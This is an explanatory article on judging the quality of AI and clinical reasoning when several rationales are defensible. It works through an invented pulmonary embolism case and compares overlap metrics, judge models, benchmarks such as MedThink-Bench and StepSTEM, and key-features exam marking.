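# Judging the quality of AI reasoning when there is no single correct rationale

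## What makes reasoning sound when several paths are acceptable

Evaluating AI reasoning means judging the reasons an AI system gives for an answer as well as the answer itself. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, often write out what looks like working, such as lines of algebra, a legal argument or a note explaining a diagnosis. The written reasons for an answer or decision are its rationale, and the step-by-step text a language model writes before or with its answer is a reasoning trace. Developers evaluate this text to compare models, decide whether a model is fit for use, and train the next one. In arithmetic or formal proof, an evaluator can check every line by rule. In medicine, law or policy, competent people can reason differently from the same facts and still reach a defensible decision, so evaluators can't rely on a single reference answer.

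Medical educators have graded reasoning under uncertainty for decades, and the strengths and failures of their instruments are documented. But they have had no agreed definition of clinical reasoning, as Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) point out in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*. The paper's working definition covers taking in information from several sources over time, forming and revising a picture of the patient's problem, and justifying a defensible decision about what to do.

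### One patient and three rationales

A 45-year-old man comes to an emergency department after five hours of chest pain and breathlessness. The doctor finds that one of his legs is swollen. One defensible decision is to test for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs, usually caused by a clot that broke loose from a deep vein in the leg. Three rationales, invented for this example, lead to that decision.

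The "clot rationale" builds on the leg:

> He has chest pain and breathlessness, and one leg is swollen. A clot in a deep vein could explain the swelling, and a piece of it could have travelled to his lungs. That makes pulmonary embolism likely enough to order the test now.

The "danger rationale" builds on what the doctor cannot afford to miss:

> Several dangerous conditions could cause this, including a heart attack, a collapsed lung and a clot in the lungs. An electrocardiogram and a chest X-ray will help detect a heart attack or a collapsed lung, but normal results would not rule out a clot. Missing a clot could kill him, and his swollen leg makes one more likely than it seemed when he arrived, so the workup should cover it too.

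The "only-cause rationale" builds on a rule:

> He has chest pain, breathlessness and one swollen leg. Only pulmonary embolism causes chest pain and breathlessness together. That makes pulmonary embolism certain, so we should order the test now to confirm it.

The rule is false. *Advancements in Pulmonary Embolism Management*, a clinical review, describes the symptoms of embolism as non-specific, meaning that many other conditions produce them. Most patients with an embolism do have chest pain and shortness of breath, as Lee and Herman (2025) note in *Clinical Decision-Making Case*, a teaching case for emergency doctors. But it does not follow that most patients with these symptoms have an embolism, let alone all of them.

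A marker who looks only at the final decision gives all three rationales full marks. Marking by resemblance to a model text is worse, because it can score bad reasoning above good. Suppose an examiner uses the clot rationale as the reference rationale, the expert-approved text against which to mark the others. The badly reasoned only-cause rationale would score higher than the danger rationale, because it repeats the reference's opening sentence word for word and much of its last one. The danger rationale is medically sound but never uses the word "embolism".

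The false step matters even though the decision was right, because the same rule will be applied to other patients. For a man with chest pain, breathlessness, two normal legs and an electrocardiogram that shows a heart attack, the rule would still give embolism as a certain diagnosis. There is some evidence that language models' good final answers can follow weaker reasoning of this kind. Jiang and colleagues describe a test of 21 models on 29 standard cases in which the models did best at final diagnosis and management, and worst at the early step of listing possible diagnoses. They tended to settle on one diagnosis while others were still possible.

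A marker can accept several routes without accepting every route, and has to judge each one partly by its own rules. For example, emergency doctors have several validated procedures for deciding who needs which test for embolism. *Guidelines for the Initial Assessment of Respiratory Distress in the Emergency Department* names five, including the Wells and Geneva scores, and its experts advise doctors to follow whichever one they choose to the end. A doctor may pick any suitable procedure but should not combine the convenient parts of two.

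### Four criteria for judging a step

Researchers who grade reasoning traces have used many overlapping standards. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, surveyed them and sorted them under four headings:

- Factuality: the information in the step is true, judged against the question or a reliable outside source.
- Validity: the step follows correctly from what came before it.
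- Coherence: the earlier steps have supplied what this step needs, so that the reader has no gap to fill.
- Utility: the step makes progress towards the correct answer.

Applied to the man with the swollen leg, they come out as follows.

| Criterion | Clot rationale | Danger rationale | Only-cause rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Met | Met | Not met: other conditions cause both symptoms |
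| Validity | Met if probable support is enough, not by strict logic | Met if probable support is enough, not by strict logic | Met by strict logic, given the false rule |
| Coherence | Met | Arguable: no explanation of why a leg bears on a clot in the lungs | Met |
| Utility | Met | Met | Met for this patient |

The only-cause rationale fails one of the four criteria, and that failure is enough to make it unsound. A marker who averaged the four would give it three-quarters of the marks, and might give the danger rationale the same score if they were strict about coherence.

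Coherence is hard to mark because human annotators disagree considerably about which steps a writer may take for granted. The danger rationale, for example, leaves out that clots in the leg travel to the lungs. Any doctor will fill in that step, but a first-week medical student may not. Because of this disagreement, the survey found few datasets or automatic methods for judging coherence.

A step can help reach the right answer and still be logically wrong, as the only-cause rule is. Some researchers used progress towards the right answer as a substitute for logical correctness, because having experts check each step is expensive and they assumed that useful steps are mostly correct. Several groups have since found that the two measures work better together than either does alone.

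### Why a good clinical step need not follow by strict logic

Validity is the awkward row in the table because not all reasoning is deductive. In deduction, true premises guarantee the conclusion. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical language models, contrasts this with induction, which infers a general principle from particular observations, and abduction, which infers the most likely explanation for observations. Neither has to reach a firm conclusion. The clot rationale is abductive because it offers one explanation for the leg, the pain and the breathlessness. A strained calf muscle together with a chest infection would also explain them.

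The swollen leg changes the estimated probability of disease. Doctors may use judgement or a scoring rule to combine symptoms, examination findings and risk factors into a pre-test probability, an estimate of how likely the disease is before any test for it. The Wells rule and the revised Geneva score both take account of clinical signs of a clot in a deep vein, as the assessment procedure in *Brief cardiovascular imaging with pocket-size ultrasound devices* illustrates, so doctors using either would include the swollen leg in their estimate.

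Some invented numbers show the arithmetic. Suppose that 15 in every 100 men with these symptoms have an embolism, and that a swollen leg is four times as common among the men who have one as among the men who do not. Before the doctor looks at the leg, the odds of embolism are 15 to 85. The finding multiplies the odds by four:

15/85 × 4 = 60/85, which is a probability of 60/145, or about 41%.

The man still probably doesn't have an embolism, but testing is right because a missed embolism can kill him, and the risks of testing, such as radiation and reactions to contrast dye, are small by comparison. So a step in clinical reasoning can be good when the finding is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, as long as the writer claims no more confidence than the evidence supports. Calling an embolism "likely enough to order the test" meets this standard, but calling it "certain"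 would fail even without the false rule.

A marker who insisted on strict entailment would wrongly mark down both good rationales on validity and pass the only-cause rationale. Anyone who applies methods for checking mathematics to medicine risks making this mistake.

Two careful doctors may also agree to test but order different tests because they judge the probability of embolism differently. A D-dimer test, which detects fragments of broken-down clot in the blood, can help exclude embolism when the pre-test probability is low or intermediate. It has limited value when suspicion is high, according to the case report *Bypassing D-dimer Testing in Suspected High-Risk Pulmonary Embolism in the Emergency Department*. A doctor who rates this man's probability as intermediate can reasonably start with the blood test, and one who rates it as high has good reason to go straight to a scan.

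### Several routes to one wrong answer

Like a correct answer, a wrong answer doesn't show how it was reached. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (Ikram, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes mathematical word problems, each with a recorded wrong answer, and looks for the different mistakes that could have produced it. In one problem, a woman buys a packet of plastic spoons, gets 5 more from her husband, uses 3 and has 12 left. The packet held 10, but the recorded wrong answer is 4, which a pupil could get by subtracting both 5 and 3 from 12.

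For each problem, a language model wrote 12 candidate traces, imitating a confident seventh-grader who makes a single mistake. To filter them, a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output, scored each trace for realism. A smaller model trained for this step then continued each trace with the final answer hidden, and the trace stayed in the set only if the continuation reached the same wrong answer. The last step grouped the remaining traces by misconception and kept one from each group. This left 1,848 questions with at least one trace, and 52.6% of them had two or more distinct routes to the same mistake.

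No child wrote these traces, and judge models decided which were realistic and which were distinct. The 52.6% figure is therefore based on plausible routes, not ones pupils are known to take. It still shows that the answer alone is not enough to identify the reasoning behind it. This matters to a tutor because a pupil who misread the question needs different help from one who chose the wrong operation.

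During filtering, the judge model gave 67.3% of the 26,584 candidate traces its top mark for realism, but only 42.9% led the smaller model to the intended wrong answer. The smaller model may account for part of the gap, because it recovered the recorded answer only about 70% of the time when it worked from the original student solutions. But some traces were defective. In one, the writer correctly got 10 for the spoon problem, then subtracted 6 without justification to reach the intended answer of 4.

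### Soundness and faithfulness

The bent spoon solution raises doubt about whether any written rationale had anything to do with how the answer came about. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers, distinguishes faithful traces from valid ones. A trace is faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. It is valid when each step is correct under the rules of the subject and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. "Soundness" is a safer word for this second property, because testing specialists use "validity" for the meaning of scores. Reasoning is sound when its facts are right and the evidence supports its steps.

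Soundness and faithfulness can occur separately. A model might have trained on hundreds of exam questions in which a swollen leg and breathlessness indicate embolism, and pick its answer from that association alone. If it then writes out the clot rationale, its reasoning is sound but unfaithful. A model whose answer did depend on the only-cause rule, and which wrote that rule down, would be faithful but unsound.

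Reading a model's written reasoning cannot establish whether it is faithful to the process that produced the answer. Researchers have to intervene, for example by altering a written step and checking whether the answer changes. Jiang and colleagues therefore assess only expressed reasoning, meaning what a response shows for a defined task and body of evidence, regardless of the process behind it. They add that most instruments from medical education rely on the assumption that a trainee's written account is a meaningful record of the trainee's thinking, which was already questionable for people and is more so for language models.

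How much faithfulness matters depends on the use. A doctor who reads a model's advice before acting on it can check whether the reasons are sound and discard them if they are not. A developer who wants to know what the model will do with the next patient also needs the reasons to be faithful, because they can't predict future answers from a written rule that played no part in this one.

Nwadike and colleagues recommend checking soundness mechanically wherever the subject allows, by verifying arithmetic, running a proof checker, or replaying the calls that a model made to other software. They treat marking against a rubric, a written set of criteria with descriptions of performance, as a fallback that yields weaker evidence. Evaluators of clinical reasoning mostly have to use rubrics, because a proof checker can't determine whether a condition is likely enough to order the test. A person or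 a model must judge the reasoning and assign a score, which then needs to be checked too.

### Evidence that a score means something

Educators call this examination validation. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, define it as collecting evidence on whether the interpretations, uses and decisions that people base on a score are appropriate. On this view nobody can declare a test valid once and for all. Evidence supports a particular use of the scores, with a particular group, to some degree. The framework they describe goes back to Samuel Messick in 1989, and the field adopted it as a standard ten years later. It has five sources of validity evidence, each of which comes down to a fairly plain question:

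- Content: do the tasks and marking rules cover the reasoning they are supposed to cover? A mark sheet with a line for "orders the test" and no line for the reason does not.
- Response process: did the examinees and the graders really do what the score presupposes? Cheating and poorly trained graders both count against it.
- Internal structure: do the parts of the test fit together, and do different graders give similar marks?
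- Relations to other variables: does the score rise and fall with the things it ought to, so that experienced doctors, say, do better than students?
- Consequences: what good or harm comes of using the score?

*Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment tool in colonoscopy* applies the whole set of checks to a practical skill. An expert panel reviewed the content, one expert supervised every session, and the researchers measured how consistent scores were across two simulated cases. They also compared novices, intermediates and experts, set a pass mark, and checked how it performed.

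Such completeness is not typical. *A Scoping Review of Assessments in Undergraduate Medical Education* found that the two most common sources of evidence were relations to other variables, examined in 63% of its studies, and internal structure, examined in 47%. Strong evidence from one source does not make up for missing evidence from another. Cook and Hatala give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Yet by the time they wrote, doctors had largely stopped recommending it for screening because it led to needless biopsies and to treatment that often did not help patients.

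Reliability, or how much a score would stay the same across other cases, graders or occasions, belongs under internal structure. Cronbach's alpha, a widely used reliability statistic, describes how much the items of a test rise and fall together across test takers. For k items, it equals k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / variance of total scores). Alpha can be high for a test that consistently measures the wrong thing.

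Cohen's kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Two graders who each pass 90% of rationales at random will agree 82% of the time, so if two graders with those pass rates agree 90% of the time, their kappa is only 0.44. Jiang and colleagues cite an audit of 21 judge models, covering roughly half a million judgements, in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa.

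Builders of AI benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models, have rarely collected evidence of this kind. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue that builders of medical benchmarks should collect it, and that hospital records make this feasible. They tested the approach on MedQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing exam. For each question, they found ten real patient notes in which the same drug or diagnosis was the right answer. GPT-4 scored 71% on the exam questions and 28% on the notes, while Llama 3 scored 54% and 48%, so the two models' ranking reversed.

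The experiment is more a demonstration than a measurement. An exam question and a hospital note with the same correct answer may not be equally hard, GPT-4 left many of the notes unanswered, and both models are long out of date. Still, users of MedQA had been assuming without evidence that exam scores reflect clinical performance. The problem also extends beyond medicine. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, calls for better evidence that language-model benchmarks measure what their builders claim, and provides a checklist for new ones.

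## Comparing a rationale with one written reference

The easiest way to mark a rationale is to have a computer calculate an overlap metric, which measures how closely the text matches a reference rationale. The best-known overlap metrics, BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, come from research on translation, summarisation and image captioning, and researchers later applied them to explanations. They need no expert at marking time and can score thousands of texts in minutes. But a good deal of evidence suggests that their scores do not reflect the quality of the reasoning, and there is little evidence to the contrary.

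### How shared words become a score

Suppose an examiner has this reference for the man with the swollen leg ("unilateral" means on one side):

> unilateral leg swelling makes pulmonary embolism more likely

One candidate copies the reference but changes a word, and so contradicts it:

> unilateral leg swelling makes pulmonary embolism less likely

Another gives a sound reason in different words:

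> a clot from the calf could explain his breathlessness

The simplest metric counts the words that the two texts share, then divides by the length of each text in turn:

precision = shared words / words in the candidate

recall = shared words / words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The "less likely" copy shares seven words with the reference, and each text has eight, so precision, recall and F1 are all 7/8, or 0.875. The sound alternative shares no words and scores 0. F1 combines precision and recall because a poor candidate can easily score high on either one alone. A candidate consisting only of "pulmonary embolism" would have a precision of 1 but a recall of 2/8, which gives an F1 of 0.4.

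ROUGE-L also accounts for word order. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and uses its length instead of the number of shared words. For the "less likely" copy, the sequence is seven words long, so the score is again 0.875. The sentence "pulmonary embolism makes unilateral leg swelling more likely" has all eight words of the reference, but the longest sequence in the right order is "unilateral leg swelling more likely", so its score is 0.625.

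BLEU looks at runs of consecutive words, called n-grams, usually from one to four words long. It computes a precision for each length. In the "less likely" copy, 7 of 8 single words match, 5 of 7 pairs, 4 of 6 triples and 3 of 5 runs of four. BLEU then takes the geometric mean:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (7/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5)^(1/4) = 1 × (1/4)^(1/4) ≈ 0.71

Instead of measuring recall, BLEU applies a brevity penalty to short candidates. The penalty is 1 when the candidate is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) when the candidate's length c is less than the reference's length r. For the two-word candidate it is e^(−3), or about 0.05. BLEU also lets each n-gram in the reference match only once, so a candidate gains nothing by repeating "embolism" eight times. Standard BLEU adds up the counts over a whole test set before dividing, and a smoothed variant exists for single sentences.

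The contradiction scores far higher than the sound alternative on all of these metrics. In a longer text, changing one word would affect the scores even less.

### What embeddings repair

Exact matching fails on ordinary paraphrase. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", which means the same as the reference but shares only the word "cars" with it.

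BERTScore replaces exact matches with embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents words. The model computes an embedding for each word in its sentence, so "calf" in a medical note gets different numbers from "calf" on a farm. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The calculation then runs as follows:

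1. For each word in the reference, find the most similar word in the candidate. The average of these similarities is the recall.
2. For each word in the candidate, find the most similar word in the reference. The average is the precision.
3. Combine the two into F1 with the formula above.

Raw scores fall in a narrow band, because even unrelated sentences get fairly high values. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate a baseline b from a million randomly paired sentences and rescale each score to (score − b) / (1 − b). If b were 0.8, a raw score of 0.9 would become 0.5. Rescaling makes the numbers easier to read without changing the ranking of systems.

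With embeddings, the sound alternative no longer scores 0, since "clot" is close to "embolism" and "calf" to "leg". But the contradiction can still score higher. "More" and "less" appear in much the same contexts, so a language model tends to represent them similarly. Suppose their similarity is 0.8 and the other seven words match perfectly. Recall is then (7 + 0.8) / 8 = 0.975. If the best matches for the sound alternative average 0.6, the contradiction scores much higher. These similarities are invented, and in practice the changed word would also shift the embeddings of its neighbours a little. An optional setting that gives rare words more weight could make matters worse here, because "more", "less" and "not" are all common words.

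BERTScore was more robust than older metrics on sentence pairs designed to mislead them. But it only compares two texts, without using any medical facts. It is also of little help in judging a rationale that makes a different argument from the reference. The danger rationale, which justifies the test by the risk of missing a fatal condition, is not a paraphrase of the clot rationale, so even an ideal measure of similarity in meaning would correctly find that they differ.

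### How explanation research adopted the metrics

Researchers began applying these metrics to explanations once datasets included human-written ones to compare with. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added such explanations to a large dataset of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Researchers in this area typically scored a system by the accuracy of its answers and the BLEU score of its explanations, according to *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021). Using BLEU this way assumes that the more words and n-grams an explanation shares with the reference, the more likely it is to be good. *Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries* (2021) makes this assumption explicit, following the practice of translation and summarisation researchers.

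Cost was a good reason to want an automatic score. *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for explanations about images, spent between $108 and $117 on crowd workers' ratings of one model on one dataset. It also found that the automatic scores did not always agree with the human ratings. *WT5?!* (2020) had already described BLEU as only a loose measure of an explanation's quality, and it collected five human ratings for each of 100 examples per dataset.

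Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, tested the assumption directly. They collected explanations of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probabilities of events depend on one another, and compared people's ratings of the explanations with automatic scores. BERTScore and BLEURT agreed with the ratings better than BLEU and ROUGE did. (BLEURT is a language model trained to predict human ratings of a text from the text and a reference.)

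Even the metrics that agreed better with human ratings did not agree closely. *Chain of Explanation* (2022), a study of explanations for why a post is hateful, reports rank correlations between metric scores and human ratings of informativeness and clarity, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relationship. The correlations for informativeness and clarity were 0.31 and 0.15 for BLEU on single words, 0.34 and 0.26 for BERTScore, and 0.50 and 0.41 for BLEURT. Informativeness and clarity also differ from soundness, since a false explanation can sound informative and be clear.

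Researchers kept using the metrics after these findings. *Tell Me Why* (2024), on fact-checking in public health, acknowledges that automatic scores for explanations generally correlate poorly with human ones. It still reports automatic scores, as nearly all related work did, but adds human evaluation to compensate.

### MedThink-Bench

The most direct test on clinical reasoning comes from Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*. Their benchmark, MedThink-Bench, has 500 questions from ten public medical datasets, covering ten areas that include diagnosis, treatment, pharmacology and ethics. The team removed duplicates and questions with images, and medical experts selected questions that need several steps of reasoning. Two physicians independently wrote out the reasoning for each question as a list of steps, and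 a third settled disagreements.

Twelve language models then answered the questions and gave their reasoning. Medical experts scored each rationale by the share of necessary steps it contained. The researchers compared these scores with three kinds of automatic marking:

- Five text-similarity metrics: BLEU, ROUGE-L, BERTScore, BLEURT and METEOR, which also matches word stems and synonyms.
- A judge model with the expert steps. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, received the question, the whole rationale and one expert step at a time, and decided whether the rationale supported that step. The score was the share of steps supported.
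- The same judge without the expert steps. It had to estimate for itself how many steps the question needed and how many the rationale supplied.

| Marking method | Correlation with experts' scores, by model | Agreement with experts' ranking of the models (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Text-similarity metrics | −0.17 to 0.45 | −0.39 to 0 |
| Judge without the expert steps | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |
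| Judge with the expert steps | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |

Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Twelve models make 66 pairs. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.88 means that the judge with the expert steps agreed with the experts on 62 of them. The worst text metric agreed with the experts on only 20, fewer than the 33 expected from a random ranking. BERTScore gave its highest average, 0.630, to Med42-70B, the model that the experts rated lowest.

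Without the expert steps, the judge was lenient, with average scores between 0.82 and 0.91, while the experts' averages ran from 0.45 to 0.76. With them, it came close to the experts. Expert marking took about 62 hours on average, while GPT-4o-mini took 52 minutes and cost 80 cents.

A worked case in the preprint by Zhou and colleagues shows how a rationale can earn partial credit. A 62-year-old man, a week into a hospital stay for a stroke, develops a fever, a cough and a new shadow on his chest X-ray. The question asks which microbe is the most likely cause. The reference has three steps: the fever and blood count suggest a bacterial infection, the timing suggests pneumonia caught in hospital, and the most common cause of early hospital-acquired pneumonia in a patient not on a ventilator is *Staphylococcus aureus*. The model Llama-3.3-70B made the first two points, then chose *Streptococcus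 pneumoniae*. It scored 2/3, which is fairer than the zero it would get if only its answer were graded.

The model also wrote that the patient's white cell count of 8,900 was slightly elevated, although that is within the usual adult range. The error did not lower its score, because scoring by essential points counts the expected steps that are present and does not deduct for false statements.

The strong correlations need a similar caution. The experts' scores were counts of necessary steps, so the judge and the experts were doing much the same task. The paper describes the experts in one passage as deciding for themselves which steps were necessary, and in another as checking for the steps already written down. Either way, the result shows that a judge model can count covered steps nearly as an expert would, but not that it would recognise a sound argument that took a different route. This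 problem affects the weak results for text similarity less, because a metric that can't track coverage of the reference's own steps is unlikely to do better with unfamiliar ones.

The judge also made mistakes. Experts disagreed with about 15% of the credits it gave, and it missed about 16% of the credits they gave. In one case it credited a line of thought that the model had rejected. The average score for Llama-3.3-70B's rationales stayed between 0.54 and 0.57 when the judge's instructions were reworded. Changing the judge could matter more. Larger judges scored the same rationales between 0.52 and 0.55, but three small Llama models scored them between 0.70 and 0.89.

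MedGemma-27B had the best reasoning score but chose the right answer 38% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 scored lower for reasoning and was right 69% of the time. Zhou and colleagues explain that a model can give a wrong answer after partly correct reasoning, or reach the right one through flawed reasoning. The scores may also partly reflect how much each model wrote, because a model loses the mark for any obvious step it doesn't state.

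### Adding more references

The usual fix is to collect several references. The e-SNLI dataset has three human explanations for each validation and test item, and researchers have computed BLEU against two or all three of them, as in *Weakly Supervised Explainable Phrasal Reasoning with Neural Fuzzy Logic* (2021). Standard BLEU pools the n-grams of all the references, so a candidate can match parts of several at once. This is risky for judging reasoning, because a rationale that combines parts of two good arguments can score well without being a good argument.

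*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026), an April 2026 paper, keeps the references apart. Its benchmark, StepSTEM, has 283 graduate-level problems in science, engineering and mathematics that combine text with images. For each reference solution, a program aligns the model's steps with the reference's steps. It may skip steps but must keep them in order. A judge model separately checks how many of the reference's key points appear anywhere in the trace. The two results combine into one score, and the trace keeps its best score over all the references:

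final score = max over references k of score(trace, reference k)

Experts wrote the alternative solutions, with some strategies suggested by language models, and kept only those that were correct and substantially different from the others. In one problem, the task is to find the angular momentum of two masses rotating about a point. One reference computes each mass's contribution directly, and the other uses the inertia tensor, a table of numbers that describes how mass is spread around a point. Two models reached the right answer, one by each method. Their reasoning traces scored 0.65 and 0.70, each against the reference it resembled.

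The researchers also compare each trace's best match with its worst. They plot the gap for each model rather than tabulating it, and describe the differences as substantial. A model could follow a correct strategy and still score low against one particular reference, which would have been its only score if the problem had no other references. Part of the gap may be noise in the scoring, though. The maximum of several noisy scores also tends to be too high, so using three references gives every trace, good or bad, more chances to get a score that is too high.

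Finding real alternatives was also hard. Only 72 of the 283 problems have a second solution and 14 have a third, so for about three-quarters of the benchmark, taking the best match still means comparing with a single reference.

A bigger limitation is that models that can write but not draw lose points even when their answers are right. The reference solutions contain image steps as well as text steps, and a trace without images gets no credit for the image steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro's traces averaged 42.9 out of 100 when its final answer was right, while GPT-5.4 paired with an image generator averaged 68.8 when its final answer was wrong. This is intentional, because the benchmark is meant to test reasoning with pictures. But anyone who used the score to measure soundness would rank the illustrated wrong solutions above the correct text-only ones.

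The same thing happens with the swollen leg. Suppose the examiner adds "a clot from the calf could explain his breathlessness" as a second reference. That sentence's score rises from 0 to 1. A third doctor uses one of the validated procedures and writes "his Wells score puts embolism in the likely range". Its word-level F1 is 0.24 against the first reference and 0.22 against the second, so its best score is still low. The new reference also gives a score of 0.95 to the wrong sentence "a clot from the calf could not explain his breathlessness".

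Scoring a rationale against its closest reference removes the penalty for any line of reasoning that the references include. For any other line of reasoning, the score measures only its similarity to the closest reference, which is unrelated to whether it is sound. Adding references makes such cases rarer but can't eliminate them in a subject where new combinations of findings keep producing new arguments, and each reference takes expert time.

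### Using the reference as a guide

A looser approach lets a judge model consult the reference while it checks the candidate's steps. *SPARE*, by Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, takes this approach to label solution steps automatically. A language model reads the question, the reference solution and the candidate solution together. For each candidate step, it identifies any relevant material, explains its assessment, and labels the step correct or incorrect. The relevant material can be one or more reference steps, a sentence in the question, or another candidate step, and some steps may have none.

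Matching one step to several reference steps allows for solutions that divide the work differently. If a candidate does in one line what the reference does in three, the model can check that line against all three. About 20% of the steps in the researchers' hand-labelled examples needed more than one match.

What gets assessed also depends on whether the check starts from the reference or the rationale. The judge in MedThink-Bench takes each expert step and looks for it in the rationale, so it never has to assess anything extra the rationale contains. SPARE starts from each step of the rationale, so a marker using it on the pneumonia case would have to label the sentence about the "slightly elevated" white cell count, and could mark it wrong.

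Rizvi and colleagues checked SPARE's labels against their own on 30 primary-school word problems and 56 harder competition problems. SPARE labelled 87.5% of steps correctly on the word problems and 76.2% on the competition problems. An older method, which matches each step to a single reference step, labelled 75.6% correctly on the word problems. SPARE was better at accepting correct steps than at catching incorrect ones. It missed 30% of the incorrect steps that matched a single reference step and 33% of those that matched several.

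The labels also have a weakness as training data. The team used them to train process reward models, which score each step of a reasoning trace, and tested the models on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first error in a solution. On competition problems, the better of the two models accepted 89% of the correct solutions but found the first error in only 16% of the flawed ones. A model trained on human labels found it in 48%, though that model was larger and had about six times as much training data.

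The researchers say that SPARE does not penalise valid alternative solutions. The design makes this plausible, since a step that matches nothing in the reference can still be labelled correct. But their accuracy figures group steps by the number of matches, not by whether the solution took a different route, so they don't test the claim directly. All the tasks also had a fixed right answer. In a clinical case, the judge model would have to decide whether an unmatched step is a good reason without help from the reference. Metrics that use no reference have this problem with every step.

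### When overlap is still defensible

Overlap metrics do work in machine translation, the field that produced BLEU. Zhang and colleagues report that BLEU's scores for whole translation systems in a 2018 competition correlated with human judgements at 0.97 or higher for six of the seven languages translated into English. The correlation for Turkish was 0.66, with only five systems to compare.

Averaging over many sentences helps, because a good translation that uses unusual words barely lowers its system's average score. But averaging can't be the whole explanation, since the MedThink-Bench rankings also averaged over hundreds of questions and were still wrong. Rationales for the same decision, unlike translations of the same sentence, don't have to convey the same content, so a model that habitually argues differently from the reference loses marks on every question.

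Overlap with the reference is a reasonable measure when acceptable answers must use nearly the same words. An evaluator could use it to check whether a model has quoted the relevant line of a guideline or copied a patient's symptoms accurately from the notes. Even then, doses, negations and comparisons need an exact check. For more open tasks, the evaluator should first show that the metric agrees with expert ratings on the same kind of task and model.

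Overlap also has uses besides judging quality. It can show that a model has reproduced a reference from its training data. After a model update, it can identify which rationales have changed, so a doctor doesn't have to reread them all. The doctor should still read changed rationales with high overlap scores, because changing a single word, such as "more", can alter the meaning.

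## Crediting essential decisions and reasoning points

A marker can list the few points that a good answer must contain and check for each one, instead of comparing whole texts. The most accurate judge in the MedThink-Bench study did this, checking for steps that physicians had written down. Medical examiners have long marked decisions this way. Their best-documented format is the key-features problem, a short case with a few questions about only its most important decisions.

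### How a key-features problem works

Georges Bordage and Gordon Page introduced the term "key feature" in 1987, and the Medical Council of Canada adopted the format for its qualifying examination in 1992. It replaced the patient management problem, a written simulation that took candidates through one patient's history, examination, tests and diagnosis, sometimes for 90 minutes. Farmer and Page (2005), in *A practical guide to assessing clinical decision-making skills*, list problems with the older format: its scores were unreliable, experienced doctors did not outscore junior ones as expected, and the marking tended to reward thorough data gathering over good decisions. The last of these problems has since reappeared in tests of AI.

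A key feature is a decision or finding in a case that is critical to handling it well and is often missed. Under the Medical Council of Canada's *Guidelines for the Development of Key Feature Problems & Test Cases* (2012), test writers choose a clinical problem and an age group, think of several real patients, and ask which steps were critical and where a new graduate would struggle. They keep two or three of these steps and give no marks for anything else, even if it is sensible. For example, a case of knee pain might give marks for only one diagnosis, an infected joint, because new doctors are most likely to miss it.

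Candidates either write a few words or choose from a menu, typically of 15 to 20 options, that includes common mistakes and some correct steps that earn nothing. Written answers identify weak candidates better, because a menu can remind candidates of answers they would not have thought of. Each question either sets a limit, such as "list up to three", or asks for as many answers as are appropriate, in which case the key still has a maximum that candidates can't see.

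A key can accept several good answers by listing synonyms, treating two options as interchangeable, or setting a quota. In one sample case in the *Guidelines*, which resembles the running case, a 56-year-old man has a painful lower leg and a swollen ankle. Candidates earn the first point by including deep vein thrombosis in a list of no more than two diagnoses. They earn the second by choosing at least five of six relevant items of history, such as recent surgery and long flights, from a menu of 27. Each key feature is worth one point, the case score is the average across its key features, and all cases count equally.

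A candidate loses the point, whatever else they wrote, if the answer exceeds the limit or includes a "killer" response, an action that could seriously harm the patient. The council advises writers to use killer responses sparingly, for harm that nobody would stop. Sending a patient home from the emergency department in the middle of the night could count. A new graduate's order for an unnecessary angiogram, an invasive X-ray of the arteries, would not, because a specialist would cancel it.

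Farmer and Page advise against ordinary negative marking, which subtracts points for wrong answers. It does not make scores more reliable, and it may separate candidates by their willingness to take risks. A forfeit applies only to that question, so the candidate usually loses half or a third of the marks for the case.

### A key for the man with the swollen leg

The following key, invented for this example, has two questions and three key features. The candidate writes up to three possible diagnoses for the first question and chooses up to four immediate steps from a menu for the second.

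| Key feature | Earns 1 point | Scores 0 regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Considers embolism | "Pulmonary embolism", "PE" or "clot in the lungs" | More than three diagnoses |
| Tests for embolism | CT scan of the lung arteries, or D-dimer test | More than four steps, or sending him home |
| Checks for a heart attack | Electrocardiogram | More than four steps, or sending him home |

One doctor writes "pulmonary embolism, heart attack, collapsed lung" and chooses an electrocardiogram, a chest X-ray and a CT scan. Another writes "PE, pneumonia" and chooses an electrocardiogram, a chest X-ray, a blood test for heart damage and a D-dimer test. Both score 3/3 because the key allows for their disagreement about how likely an embolism is.

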